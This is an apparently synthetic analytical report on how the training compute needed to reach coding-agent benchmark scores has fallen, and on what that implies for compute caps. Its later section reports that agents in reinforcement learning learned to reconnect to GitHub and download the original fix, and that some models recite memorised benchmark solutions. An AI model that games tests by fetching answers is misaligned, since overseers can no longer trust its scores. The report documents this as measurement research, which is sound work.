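# How the training compute needed for a given coding-agent score has fallen, and what that means for compute caps

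## Coding agents, training compute and caps: the background

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop to complete a task. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Some researchers want governments to adopt a compute cap, a rule that forbids training runs above a fixed number of FLOP, to prevent anyone from building models with dangerous abilities. Coding is a convenient ability for testing whether a cap would work, because developers publish coding scores for most new models, and small models that anyone can download now reach scores that once only the largest models could.

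### Training a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is a small piece of text or program code, such as a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters for download. In this report, "small open model" means an open-weight model with roughly 20 to 40 billion parameters in total. A frontier model is one that was among the most capable in the world when it was released.

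Training starts with pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token in a body of text that can run to trillions of tokens. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Developers may continue training on a smaller set of well-chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Code suits reinforcement learning well because a computer can assign the reward by running the program and checking the result. Another common technique, distillation, trains a model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually stronger.

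In this report, training compute includes both pre-training and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, instead recommend that regulators measure only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total.

Models also differ in how many of their parameters they use to process each token. A dense model uses all of them. A sparse model, also called a mixture-of-experts model, keeps many of its parameters in separate blocks and sends each token through only a few of those blocks. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. A sparse model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, needs enough memory to store all 30 billion but does roughly a tenth of the arithmetic per token that a dense model of the same total size does. Two models with the same total number of parameters can therefore differ widely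 in training compute.

### From language model to coding agent

A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that turns this text into actions and gives the model tools, instructions and limits during a task. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a deliberately simple scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and adds the output to the conversation, and the model generates its next action from that output. The loop runs until the model ends the task or the conversation exceeds the model's 200,000-token limit. The run that Anthropic presents as typical took 12 steps, but some others took more than 100.

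A score therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold. GPT-4's results on one set of coding tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

### SWE-bench Verified

The coding scores that researchers most often compare come from SWE-bench and its descendants. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original, *SWE-bench*, from GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss shared code. Each project's code sits in a repository. Users open issues to report bugs or request features, and programmers propose fixes as pull requests, which the project's maintainers may merge. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the cases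 in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The codebases average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, while the human solutions average 33 changed lines. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Agents failed some tasks because the tasks themselves were flawed. One required an agent to reproduce the exact wording of a warning message, which the original programmers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not read. OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench therefore had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and it was removed if any of them found a serious problem with the clarity of the issue or the fairness of the tests. This removed 68.3% of the sample. The team drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, from the remainder. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new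 benchmark, compared with 16% of the original with its best scaffold.

One of the 500 involves sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that the function kernS, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it tried to read a variable before the code had given it a value. The agent receives this report and a copy of sympy from before the repair. An agent of the kind Anthropic describes would look through the repository, write a short script that triggers the crash, edit the source code, run the script again to see whether the crash is gone, and then submit its edit.

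The agent does not see the grading, which uses two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human programmer's fix and passed afterwards. In the sympy case, the test checks that kernS now returns the right formula for the input in the report. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so it catches edits that fix the bug but break something else. The agent must pass both groups to get credit for a task, and the resolve rate is the percentage of tasks for which it gets credit.

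A high resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified shows that an agent can repair small, well-described faults in well-known Python projects, which is much narrower than software engineering. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and that nearly half come from a single repository, the web framework Django. The developers who screened the tasks judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code would finish about 90% of them within an hour, and that only three would take more than four hours. The benchmark also has defects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page puts the share of faulty tasks at 5 to 10%, and *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject many fixes that pass the tests.

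Two other benchmarks use different tasks. SWE-bench Pro, described in *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The human solutions average 107 lines across four files, and the best model tested in the paper solved 43.6% of the public portion. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks that an agent attempts by typing commands. They include compiling code, training models and configuring systems. Terminal-Bench also uses tests to decide whether the agent succeeded.

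### Why some people want to cap training compute

An AI system depends on data, algorithms and computing hardware. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad in seconds, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating compute on that difference. A large training run is hard to hide because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Governments can also restrict access to chips more easily than access to information. A handful of companies dominate key steps in making the chips, so regulators have few companies to watch.

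Compute is also easy to quantify. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy around 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 1,000 for a year, though real runs are slower. Developers plan runs of this size carefully, so they know how much compute they will use before they begin, and a regulator can act before the model exists. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much computing a customer did without seeing the customer's data or model design. A developer also can't easily get around a compute cap by choosing a smaller run, since with the same algorithms less compute generally gives a weaker model.

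Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives another reason to restrict training rather than use. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once the model is trained, its parameters are files, and a country that says it has deleted every copy has no good way to prove it. Barnett therefore considers preventing the training of a dangerous model far more practical than containing it afterwards.

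A cap would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, whereas rules so far have used thresholds only to trigger other duties. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must test for and reduce serious risks from general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler support using such thresholds as a first filter, but they think compute is too crude to determine on its own what a developer must do. Compute tracks a model's prediction error, prediction error tracks its abilities, and abilities track the risk it poses, but each of these relationships is loose. Advocates of a cap accept this imprecision in return for a limit that other countries can check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes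 prohibiting runs above 10^24 FLOP.

### A fixed cap and a falling requirement

The loose link that matters most for a cap is the one between compute and ability, because it shifts over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the mechanism in a small formal model. Let b be the compute budget of a training run and p the performance of the resulting model. The algorithms available in year t determine how one turns into the other:

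p = f_t(b), with f_{t+1}(b) > f_t(b)

The same budget achieves better performance each year, which is called the performance effect. The budget needed for a given level of performance also shrinks each year, which is called the access effect. In image recognition, the field with the longest record, the compute needed to reach 93% accuracy on a standard test halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

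Pilz and colleagues measure access in money, so their measure includes the falling price of chips. A cap set in FLOP does not depend on that price. Cheaper chips let more people afford a training run of the permitted size, but only better algorithms, data and training methods reduce the number of operations an ability requires. If these keep improving, the performance achievable under a fixed cap will keep rising.

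People who favour compute limits know that better algorithms weaken a fixed cap. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve, and Barnett wants restrictions on the research that produces the improvements. How urgent such measures are depends on how fast the required compute falls. The estimates Barnett cites for AI in general range widely, from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year. If a cap were set at a tenth of the compute that some ability needs today, a steady threefold annual decline would bring the ability under the cap in about two years, and a sixtyfold decline would do so in less than seven months.

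For coding agents the question comes down to one quantity, the least training compute with which anyone has reached score S by date t. Write it as C(S, t):

C(S, t) = the smallest training compute of any model that was out by date t and scores at least S

This is called the minimum-compute curve when plotted against time for a fixed score S. It drops in a step whenever a model reaches S with less compute than any earlier model, and otherwise stays flat, because a model that needs more compute doesn't change the minimum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies much the same idea to general AI capability by looking for later models that match earlier ones with less compute.

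An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A frontier model becomes the first to resolve 50% of a benchmark's tasks, using 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and exactly a year later another model does it with 10^24. These are a matched pair, meaning the first frontier model to reach a score and a later model that reached it with less training compute. The catch-up rate, the factor by which C(S, t) falls in a year, is 10. A cap's protective life against a score is the time until someone can train a model to that score with less compute than the cap. If a government had set a cap of 2 × 10^24 FLOP on the day the first model appeared, the cap's protective life against the 50% score would have been at most a year. It could have been shorter, because C(S, t) only reflects models that developers have trained, and a recipe that needed less compute may have been available for months before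 anyone tried it.

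## When two models can be said to have reached the same score

In that invented example, a score of 50% meant the same thing for both models. Published scores are rarely so easy to compare, because developers choose their own scaffolds and settings and sometimes edit the tasks. A score depends on five things:

S(m, T, h, k, e) = the percentage of the tasks in set T that model m solves in scaffold h, with k attempts per task and reasoning effort e

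Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much text a model generates to work through a problem before it acts. A later model L matches a frontier model F if

S(L, T, h, k, e_L) ≥ S(F, T, h, k, e_F)

Both models must be tested on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts and the same or a closely similar scaffold. Their reasoning efforts can differ, since one developer's "high" setting has no fixed relation to another's, but whoever publishes the comparison has to report both settings.

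A comparison by Vals AI, a company that tests models, comes close to meeting these conditions. The company ran dozens of models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. It kept each provider's default settings, except that it raised the limit on output length. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, both solved 350 tasks, or 70.0%. They also did about equally well at each level of difficulty. Sonnet 4.5 solved 83% of the tasks that take an engineer less than 15 minutes, and Qwen3.6-27B solved 81%. The figures were 67% and 68% for tasks that take 15 minutes to an hour, and 31% and 33% for tasks that take one to four hours.

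Scores also vary by chance. If each result were a random draw, a 70% score on 500 tasks would have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, and two independent scores would have to differ by nearly 6 points to be statistically distinguishable. The real margin is probably somewhat smaller, because both models face the same tasks and tend to fail the same hard ones, but a lead of a point or two is still too small to show that one model is better.

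### One model, three scaffolds

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) lists three scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified: 76.0%, 74.6% and 68.4%. Alibaba's Qwen team ran the competing models itself, with up to 300 turns per task. The SWE-agent scaffold gives the model a command line and tools for viewing and editing files, while OpenHands is a more elaborate scaffold specialised for software engineering.

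| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 74.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2 | 67.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6 | 71.1 | 71.3 |

Qwen3-Coder-Next is a sparse model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Whether it matches Sonnet 4.5 depends on the scaffold. It is 2.7 points ahead in mini-SWE-agent, 3.3 behind in OpenHands and 5.4 behind in SWE-agent. The choice of scaffold can matter even more on SWE-bench Pro, where DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 46.0% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 32.4% in mini-SWE-agent.

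Training explains part of this. The Qwen team trained models on logs of agents working in one scaffold and tested them in others. More logs improved the results in the same scaffold, but the gains carried over only weakly. Qwen3-Coder-Next trained on logs from several scaffolds, including all three in the table, which may be why its scores are so close together. By contrast, the scores of CWM, a dense open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from Meta, varied widely between scaffolds. According to *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, the model solved 53.9% of SWE-bench Verified in Meta's own scaffold, 42.1% when that scaffold offered only a command line, 37.6% in mini-SWE-agent, and between 36.0% and 42.6% in OpenHands, depending on how many turns Meta allowed.

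Scaffolds also change while keeping their names. According to the SWE-bench leaderboard, results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because the two versions read the model's commands in different ways. Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Scores rose significantly, and Epoch's default chart no longer shows the older results.

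Testing two models in the same scaffold removes one difference between them, but that scaffold may suit one model better. Giving each model its best scaffold avoids this problem. It is also closer to what would worry a regulator, since anyone who downloads a model can pair it with whatever software works best. But nobody knows when they have found the best scaffold, and developers search harder for their own models. Results from a shared scaffold are therefore better evidence that two models match, as long as the models also match in a second one.

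The tie between Qwen3.6-27B and Sonnet 4.5 needs this check because mini-SWE-agent was Sonnet 4.5's worst scaffold by more than 6 points. The tie roughly holds when both models have similar tools in other scaffolds. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* reports that the model scored 77.2% in an internal scaffold with a command line and file-editing tools, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.0% with similar tools in SWE-agent.

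### Repeated attempts and reasoning effort

Meta reports two scores for CWM, 53.9% and 65.8%. The lower one is the average of four runs with one attempt per task. For the higher one, the model wrote 16 candidate fixes and 40 new tests for each task. Meta's software discarded the tests that failed to reproduce the bug and kept the five most common of those left. It then took the candidates that passed the most of the project's existing tests, ran the five new tests on them and submitted the candidate that did best. A simpler method, submitting the fix the model produced most often, scored 58.4%.

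Since the selection never uses the benchmark's hidden tests, 65.8% is a real result for the whole system. But it is comparable only to the score of a frontier model given 16 attempts and the same selection procedure. Meta calls both figures "pass@1" because the system submits only one fix, although that label usually means the model made only one attempt.

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts passes the hidden tests. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, then

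pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If CWM had a 53.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, 40 attempts would solve practically all of them. Its actual pass@40 was 80.4%, so it failed all 40 attempts on about a fifth of the tasks. Pass@k also overstates what a user would get, because a user has no hidden tests to identify the correct fix among the failures.

The number of attempts can reverse a ranking. AI Productivity's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Tops SWE-rebench at Pass@5 With Only 3B Active Parameters* lists results from SWE-rebench, another benchmark of software repairs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% with one attempt and 58.3% with five, while Qwen3-Coder-Next rose from 40.0% to 64.6%. Extra attempts use more compute when the model runs, which can replace some of the compute used in training.

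Qwen3.6-27B's widely noticed score of 90.0% owes little to repeated sampling. An independent researcher with the username mrguo6221 reported it on Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models. The model had one attempt at each task, plus retries on 13 tasks where the software had crashed. The retries recovered six tasks, and regrading four others with access to a live website brought the total to 450. Without the retries and regrading, the score was 88.0%. The researcher measured only 67.8% for the model in mini-SWE-agent, so nearly all of the gain came from the scaffold. It combined Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with about 47,000 lines of the researcher's own code, which sits between the agent and the model.

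The researcher has not published that code. To address suspicions that it was tailored to the benchmark, they replaced Claude Code with Alibaba's equivalent and still got 87.4%. But this test kept the unpublished code, which is where any tailoring would be. Until others can inspect the code, the 90% is a claim about what a private system can do with Qwen3.6-27B, and it can't be used to show that the model matched another model's score.

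Changing a model's reasoning effort can shift its score as much as changing its scaffold. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of longer tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 54% of tasks at medium effort, 64% at high and 67% at the highest setting. Smaller differences are hard to separate from noise. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a Princeton leaderboard that uses a reduced set of tasks, lists Sonnet 4.5 at 72% with high effort and 68% without it, but two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 on the same leaderboard differed by 14 points.

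Users disagreed about the effort setting when Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, the successor to Qwen3.6-27B, with its highest effort level on by default. In a discussion on the model's page, one user called the published scores misleading for that reason, and another replied that Claude Opus 4.6, the rival in the table, had also run at maximum effort. The reply is sound for the purpose of matching scores, but Qwen3.8-27B does generate more text. In Vals AI's tests, it used 2.0 million tokens per task, while Opus 4.6 used 1.2 million.

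### A corrected test beside an official score

A more serious problem is that the same table compares scores from different versions of SWE-bench Pro, and the scaffolds may also have differed. It lists Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, at 61.7%, about 8 points above Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's largest models, at 53.4%. In the notes below the table, the Qwen team explains that it corrected faulty tasks and ran every model in Claude Code except Opus 4.6, for which it copied the officially reported score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* gives the same 53.4% for Opus 4.6 at the launch of its successor.

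The corrections could account for the whole gap. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit with software engineers and AI agents that found about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct fixes, some instructions omitted requirements, and some tests were so loose that incomplete fixes could pass. The agent-assisted review counted 200 broken tasks, and the human engineers counted 249. Opus 4.6 would need credit for about 61 more tasks to reach 61.7%. The Qwen team doesn't say how many tasks it corrected, and repairing a loose test would lower scores, so the size and even the direction of the effect are uncertain.

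Results for Qwen3.6-27B suggest that the corrected tasks are easier to score well on. It scored 53.5% on them, which would mean this older model had matched Opus 4.6 if the table is taken as it stands. But in Vals AI's shared scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-27B scored 70.0% and Opus 4.6 scored 78.2%. This is only a rough check, because the two benchmarks differ in other ways too.

Qwen3.8-27B may still have matched Opus 4.6, but that table isn't enough to show it. Vals AI measured Qwen3.8-27B at 86.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 7.8 points above Opus 4.6 in the same scaffold, which is a much larger gap than chance would explain. Both models solved 90% of the tasks that take an engineer less than 15 minutes, but Qwen3.8-27B solved 69% of the 42 tasks that take one to four hours, compared with 43% for Opus 4.6. But the Qwen team's own table has Opus 4.6 ahead on Terminal-Bench 2.1, by 78.2%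 to 73.0%.

Leaving out a few tasks does much less harm than changing tasks. Epoch AI drops 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. Dropping 16 tasks could shift a score by as much as 3.2 points, but when Epoch AI recalculated GPT-5 Mini's score without them, the score fell only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### Whether an equal score means equal ability

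Two models can meet every condition so far and still match only at passing tests. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, a study of whether software maintainers would accept fixes that pass the tests. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 fixes that five frontier models had written for 95 tasks, without being told who or what had written them, and either accepted each fix or requested changes. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier.

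The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much these judgements vary. METR therefore expressed the models' results as a percentage of that human rate. On this scale, the share of tasks with an acceptable fix was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. About half of the passing fixes would not have been merged. Some were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

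GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had nearly the same score, passing the tests on 61 and 60 of the 95 tasks respectively, yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. METR cautions that the agents had a single try with no feedback, whereas a human programmer would revise, and that better instructions might fix many of the faults. The study tested only frontier models, so it doesn't show whether maintainers would reject a small open model's passing fixes more often.

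A model can also pass a test by remembering the answers. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified and their solutions have been on the public internet for years, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) looked for such contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions in detail. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash recited both the description and the exact code change.

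OpenAI had also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation after the later audit.

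These figures imply a rough ceiling of 83.6%, the score of an agent that solved every task in the benchmark except the 82 faulty ones among the 138. Qwen3.8-27B scored 86.0%, so it must have passed at least 12 of the 82. Claude Opus 5, which leads Vals AI's ranking with 97.0%, must have passed at least 67. Correctly guessing a function's name may explain some of these passes, but memory is a likelier explanation for many, so above about 84% a higher score is weak evidence of greater ability. The tie at 70.0% is well below that level, though memory can help with sound tasks too.

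Agents can also look up the answer during the test. While training Qwen3-Coder-Next with reinforcement learning, the Qwen team removed the obvious ways to find the original fix, but the agents learned to reconnect the code to GitHub and download the fix. The team then blocked commands that combined a repository link with network access. Epoch AI cuts off the network and deletes each project's later history. Two models can be said to have reached the same score only if both were tested with the same precautions.

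DeepSWE avoids most of these problems. The company Datacurve wrote its 113 tasks from scratch for 91 software projects in five programming languages and never submitted the solutions to those projects. According to Epoch AI, a hand-written program grades each solution by what the code does, whatever the functions are called. Since version 1.1, grading has run in a separate, clean environment that the agent can't tamper with.

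Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified in Alibaba's scaffold but 13.3% on DeepSWE 1.1. The drop looks less damning when compared with the frontier models' results in the table. The table's SWE-bench Verified scores are from Vals AI. Its DeepSWE scores are each model's best result listed by Datacurve, which used mini-SWE-agent, except for the two Qwen models, which the Qwen team tested in Claude Code.

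| Model | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.8 | 37 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 78.2 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.0 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0 | 13.3 |

Five of these models score within 1.4 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, but their DeepSWE scores range from 12% to 52%. An equal score on the older benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee equal ability on longer, unfamiliar work. The drop isn't limited to small open models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as badly as Qwen3.6-27B, and VentureBeat reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro but zero on the first version of DeepSWE. Datacurve's results for version 1.1 don't include Sonnet 4.5, so they don't show whether it would still tie with Qwen3.6-27B on that version.

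### How far the faults distort the trend

Faults in a benchmark distort the measured rate at which required training compute is falling only if they favour later or smaller models. If a benchmark adds the same number of undeserved points to every model's score, two models with equal scores still have equal ability. The comparison of their training compute is still valid, even though "70%" overstates what either can do.

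That argument is correct within its limits, and it also lets us estimate the error. If the later model has an undeserved advantage of d points, and small models improve by r points a month, the match appears d/r months too early. Between April and August 2026, Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter models went from 70.0% to 86.0% in Vals AI's tests, or about 4 points a month. At that pace, a 6-point advantage would make the match appear six weeks too early. Because the pace comes from the suspect benchmark, this calculation shows only the rough size of the error.

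Later models seem to have some advantage. They have had more chances to encounter the tasks in training. Their developers also know which scaffolds testers use and can train for them, as the Qwen team did, whereas Sonnet 4.5 lost over 6 points in the scaffold that has become the common standard. METR found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the rate at which maintainers would accept the fixes. If that applied to small models too, one released a year after its frontier counterpart would have an advantage worth about two and a half months. METR considers its finding of a 9.6-point difference weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if we count only models that led the field when they were released.

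Size may work in the other direction, because a model with more parameters can generally memorise more. The models that OpenAI found reciting solutions were commercial ones from leading companies. OpenAI tested no small open models, so how much they have memorised is unknown. Meta removed every SWE-bench project from the agent logs it used to train CWM.

DeepSWE is the best available check, and its results are mixed. Qwen3.8-27B beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on both benchmarks, so at least some of its gains carry over to tasks it can't have memorised, although the scaffolds differ too much for a proper match. It leads GPT-5.5 by 3 points on SWE-bench Verified but trails it by 25 on DeepSWE, a gap too large to correct for with any confidence by moving the match date a few months. We should therefore treat the date of a match on SWE-bench Verified alone as the earliest date at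 which the later model could have had the same ability. The case for a match is much stronger when a second, newer benchmark also shows one.

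## How training compute is counted and estimated

A matched pair gives a catch-up rate only if we know the training compute of both models. Developers of open-weight models often publish enough for an outsider to calculate training compute within a factor of two or three. Companies such as Anthropic that sell access to closed models publish much less, and outside estimates for their models may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

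Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for a large database of AI models, describes three ways to estimate training compute when the developer gives no figure. Researchers can calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training text, multiply the time the chips ran by their speed, or infer the compute from benchmark scores. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because the chip method usually requires a guess about how efficiently the chips ran. It uses benchmark scores when other details are scarce.

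Epoch also gives each figure a 90% confidence band. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. If Epoch puts a model at 10^25 FLOP and calls the figure likely, it is 90% confident that the true number lies between 10^24 and 10^26.

### Counting operations

For a language model, a simple rule gives the approximate number of operations:

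C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 operations per active parameter per token. If the developer trains on the same text twice, D counts it twice.

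The rule is easy to apply to Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter models. They are dense, so N is simply 27 billion. The difficulty is D. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, the pre-training data for the Qwen3 generation came to 36 trillion tokens, but the company has disclosed no figure for Qwen3.5 or later generations. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-27B gives the number of parameters and layers but no token count. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens again, the result is

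6 × (27 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Halving the assumed 36 trillion training tokens would lower the estimate to 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, while reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 62 trillion tokens. An uncertainty range of 3× in each direction covers 12 to 108 trillion tokens, which seems wide enough. This report has to use the same estimate for Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B. Alibaba may have built each of them by training its predecessor further, in which case the later models used more compute.

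Sparse models need more care with N. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, N is the 3 billion active parameters, not the full 80 billion. The Qwen team started from a base model called Qwen3-Next, which it pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Qwen's model card. The base model therefore took

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

Counting all 80 billion parameters would have given 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 27 times too high. The team then continued training on code and agent logs. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* gives the token count for this stage only as "trillions". If the stage used 3 trillion tokens, it added about 0.5 × 10^23 FLOP and brought the total to 3.2 × 10^23. Any count from 2 to 10 trillion would put the total between 3.1 and 4.5 × 10^23, so the missing figure has little effect on the estimate.

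The estimate for Qwen3-Next can be partly checked against Alibaba Cloud's report that pre-training it took 9.3% as much compute as pre-training Qwen3-32B, a dense model with 32 billion parameters. If Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on all 36 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP for that model, and the estimate for Qwen3-Next is only 3.9% of that. The two percentages probably differ because Alibaba measures compute in chip-hours, and a sparse model gets less arithmetic out of each chip-hour than a dense one. The rule also leaves out some operations, such as those that increase with the length of the text, but even if missing operations explained the whole difference, the estimate for Qwen3-Next would be too low by a factor of only 2.4.

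### Multiplying chip time by chip speed

When a developer reports how long its chips ran, the calculation is

C = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and Epoch puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50%. Peak speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one in both Epoch's estimates and EU guidance.

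OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight sparse model with 20.9 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active, is a good case for this method. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that training the larger gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours and that the smaller model needed "almost 10x fewer", or roughly 210,000. Assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation,

210,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP

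The utilisation estimate could be far too high or too low. In a test described in NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 20B*, the same model ran at 1.17 × 10^14 operations per second on each H100, about 12% of the peak. At that rate, the total would fall to 0.9 × 10^23. OpenAI probably achieved higher utilisation, because the test used only 16 chips and OpenAI trained with its own optimised software. If OpenAI used 8-bit numbers and still reached 40% utilisation, the total would be about 6 × 10^23.

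We can narrow this a little by calculating the number of tokens it implies. Dividing 3.0 × 10^23 by 6 × 3.6 billion gives 14 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-20b, which is plausible. But the same assumptions give 97 trillion for gpt-oss-120b, nearly three times what Alibaba had for Qwen3. Either OpenAI used an extraordinary amount of text or its chips ran well below 40% of their peak. Alibaba's cost figure for Qwen3-Next also suggests that sparse models use chips inefficiently, so the true total for gpt-oss-20b is more likely to be below 3.0 × 10^23 than above it. However, the chip-hours probably leave out reinforcement learning, because OpenAI gives them in its account of pre-training.

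Outsiders sometimes have to guess even the chip-hours used to train a closed model. Epoch AI estimated that one large OpenAI run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The high ends of these ranges give 4.6 times as many chip-hours as the low ends, and uncertainty about utilisation widens the compute estimate further.

### The estimates for Claude models

Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its Claude models or the amount of data it trains them on, but Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of five of them for a list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Its estimate for the oldest, Claude 3 Opus, is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the table gives the other four.

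| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence | Label in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
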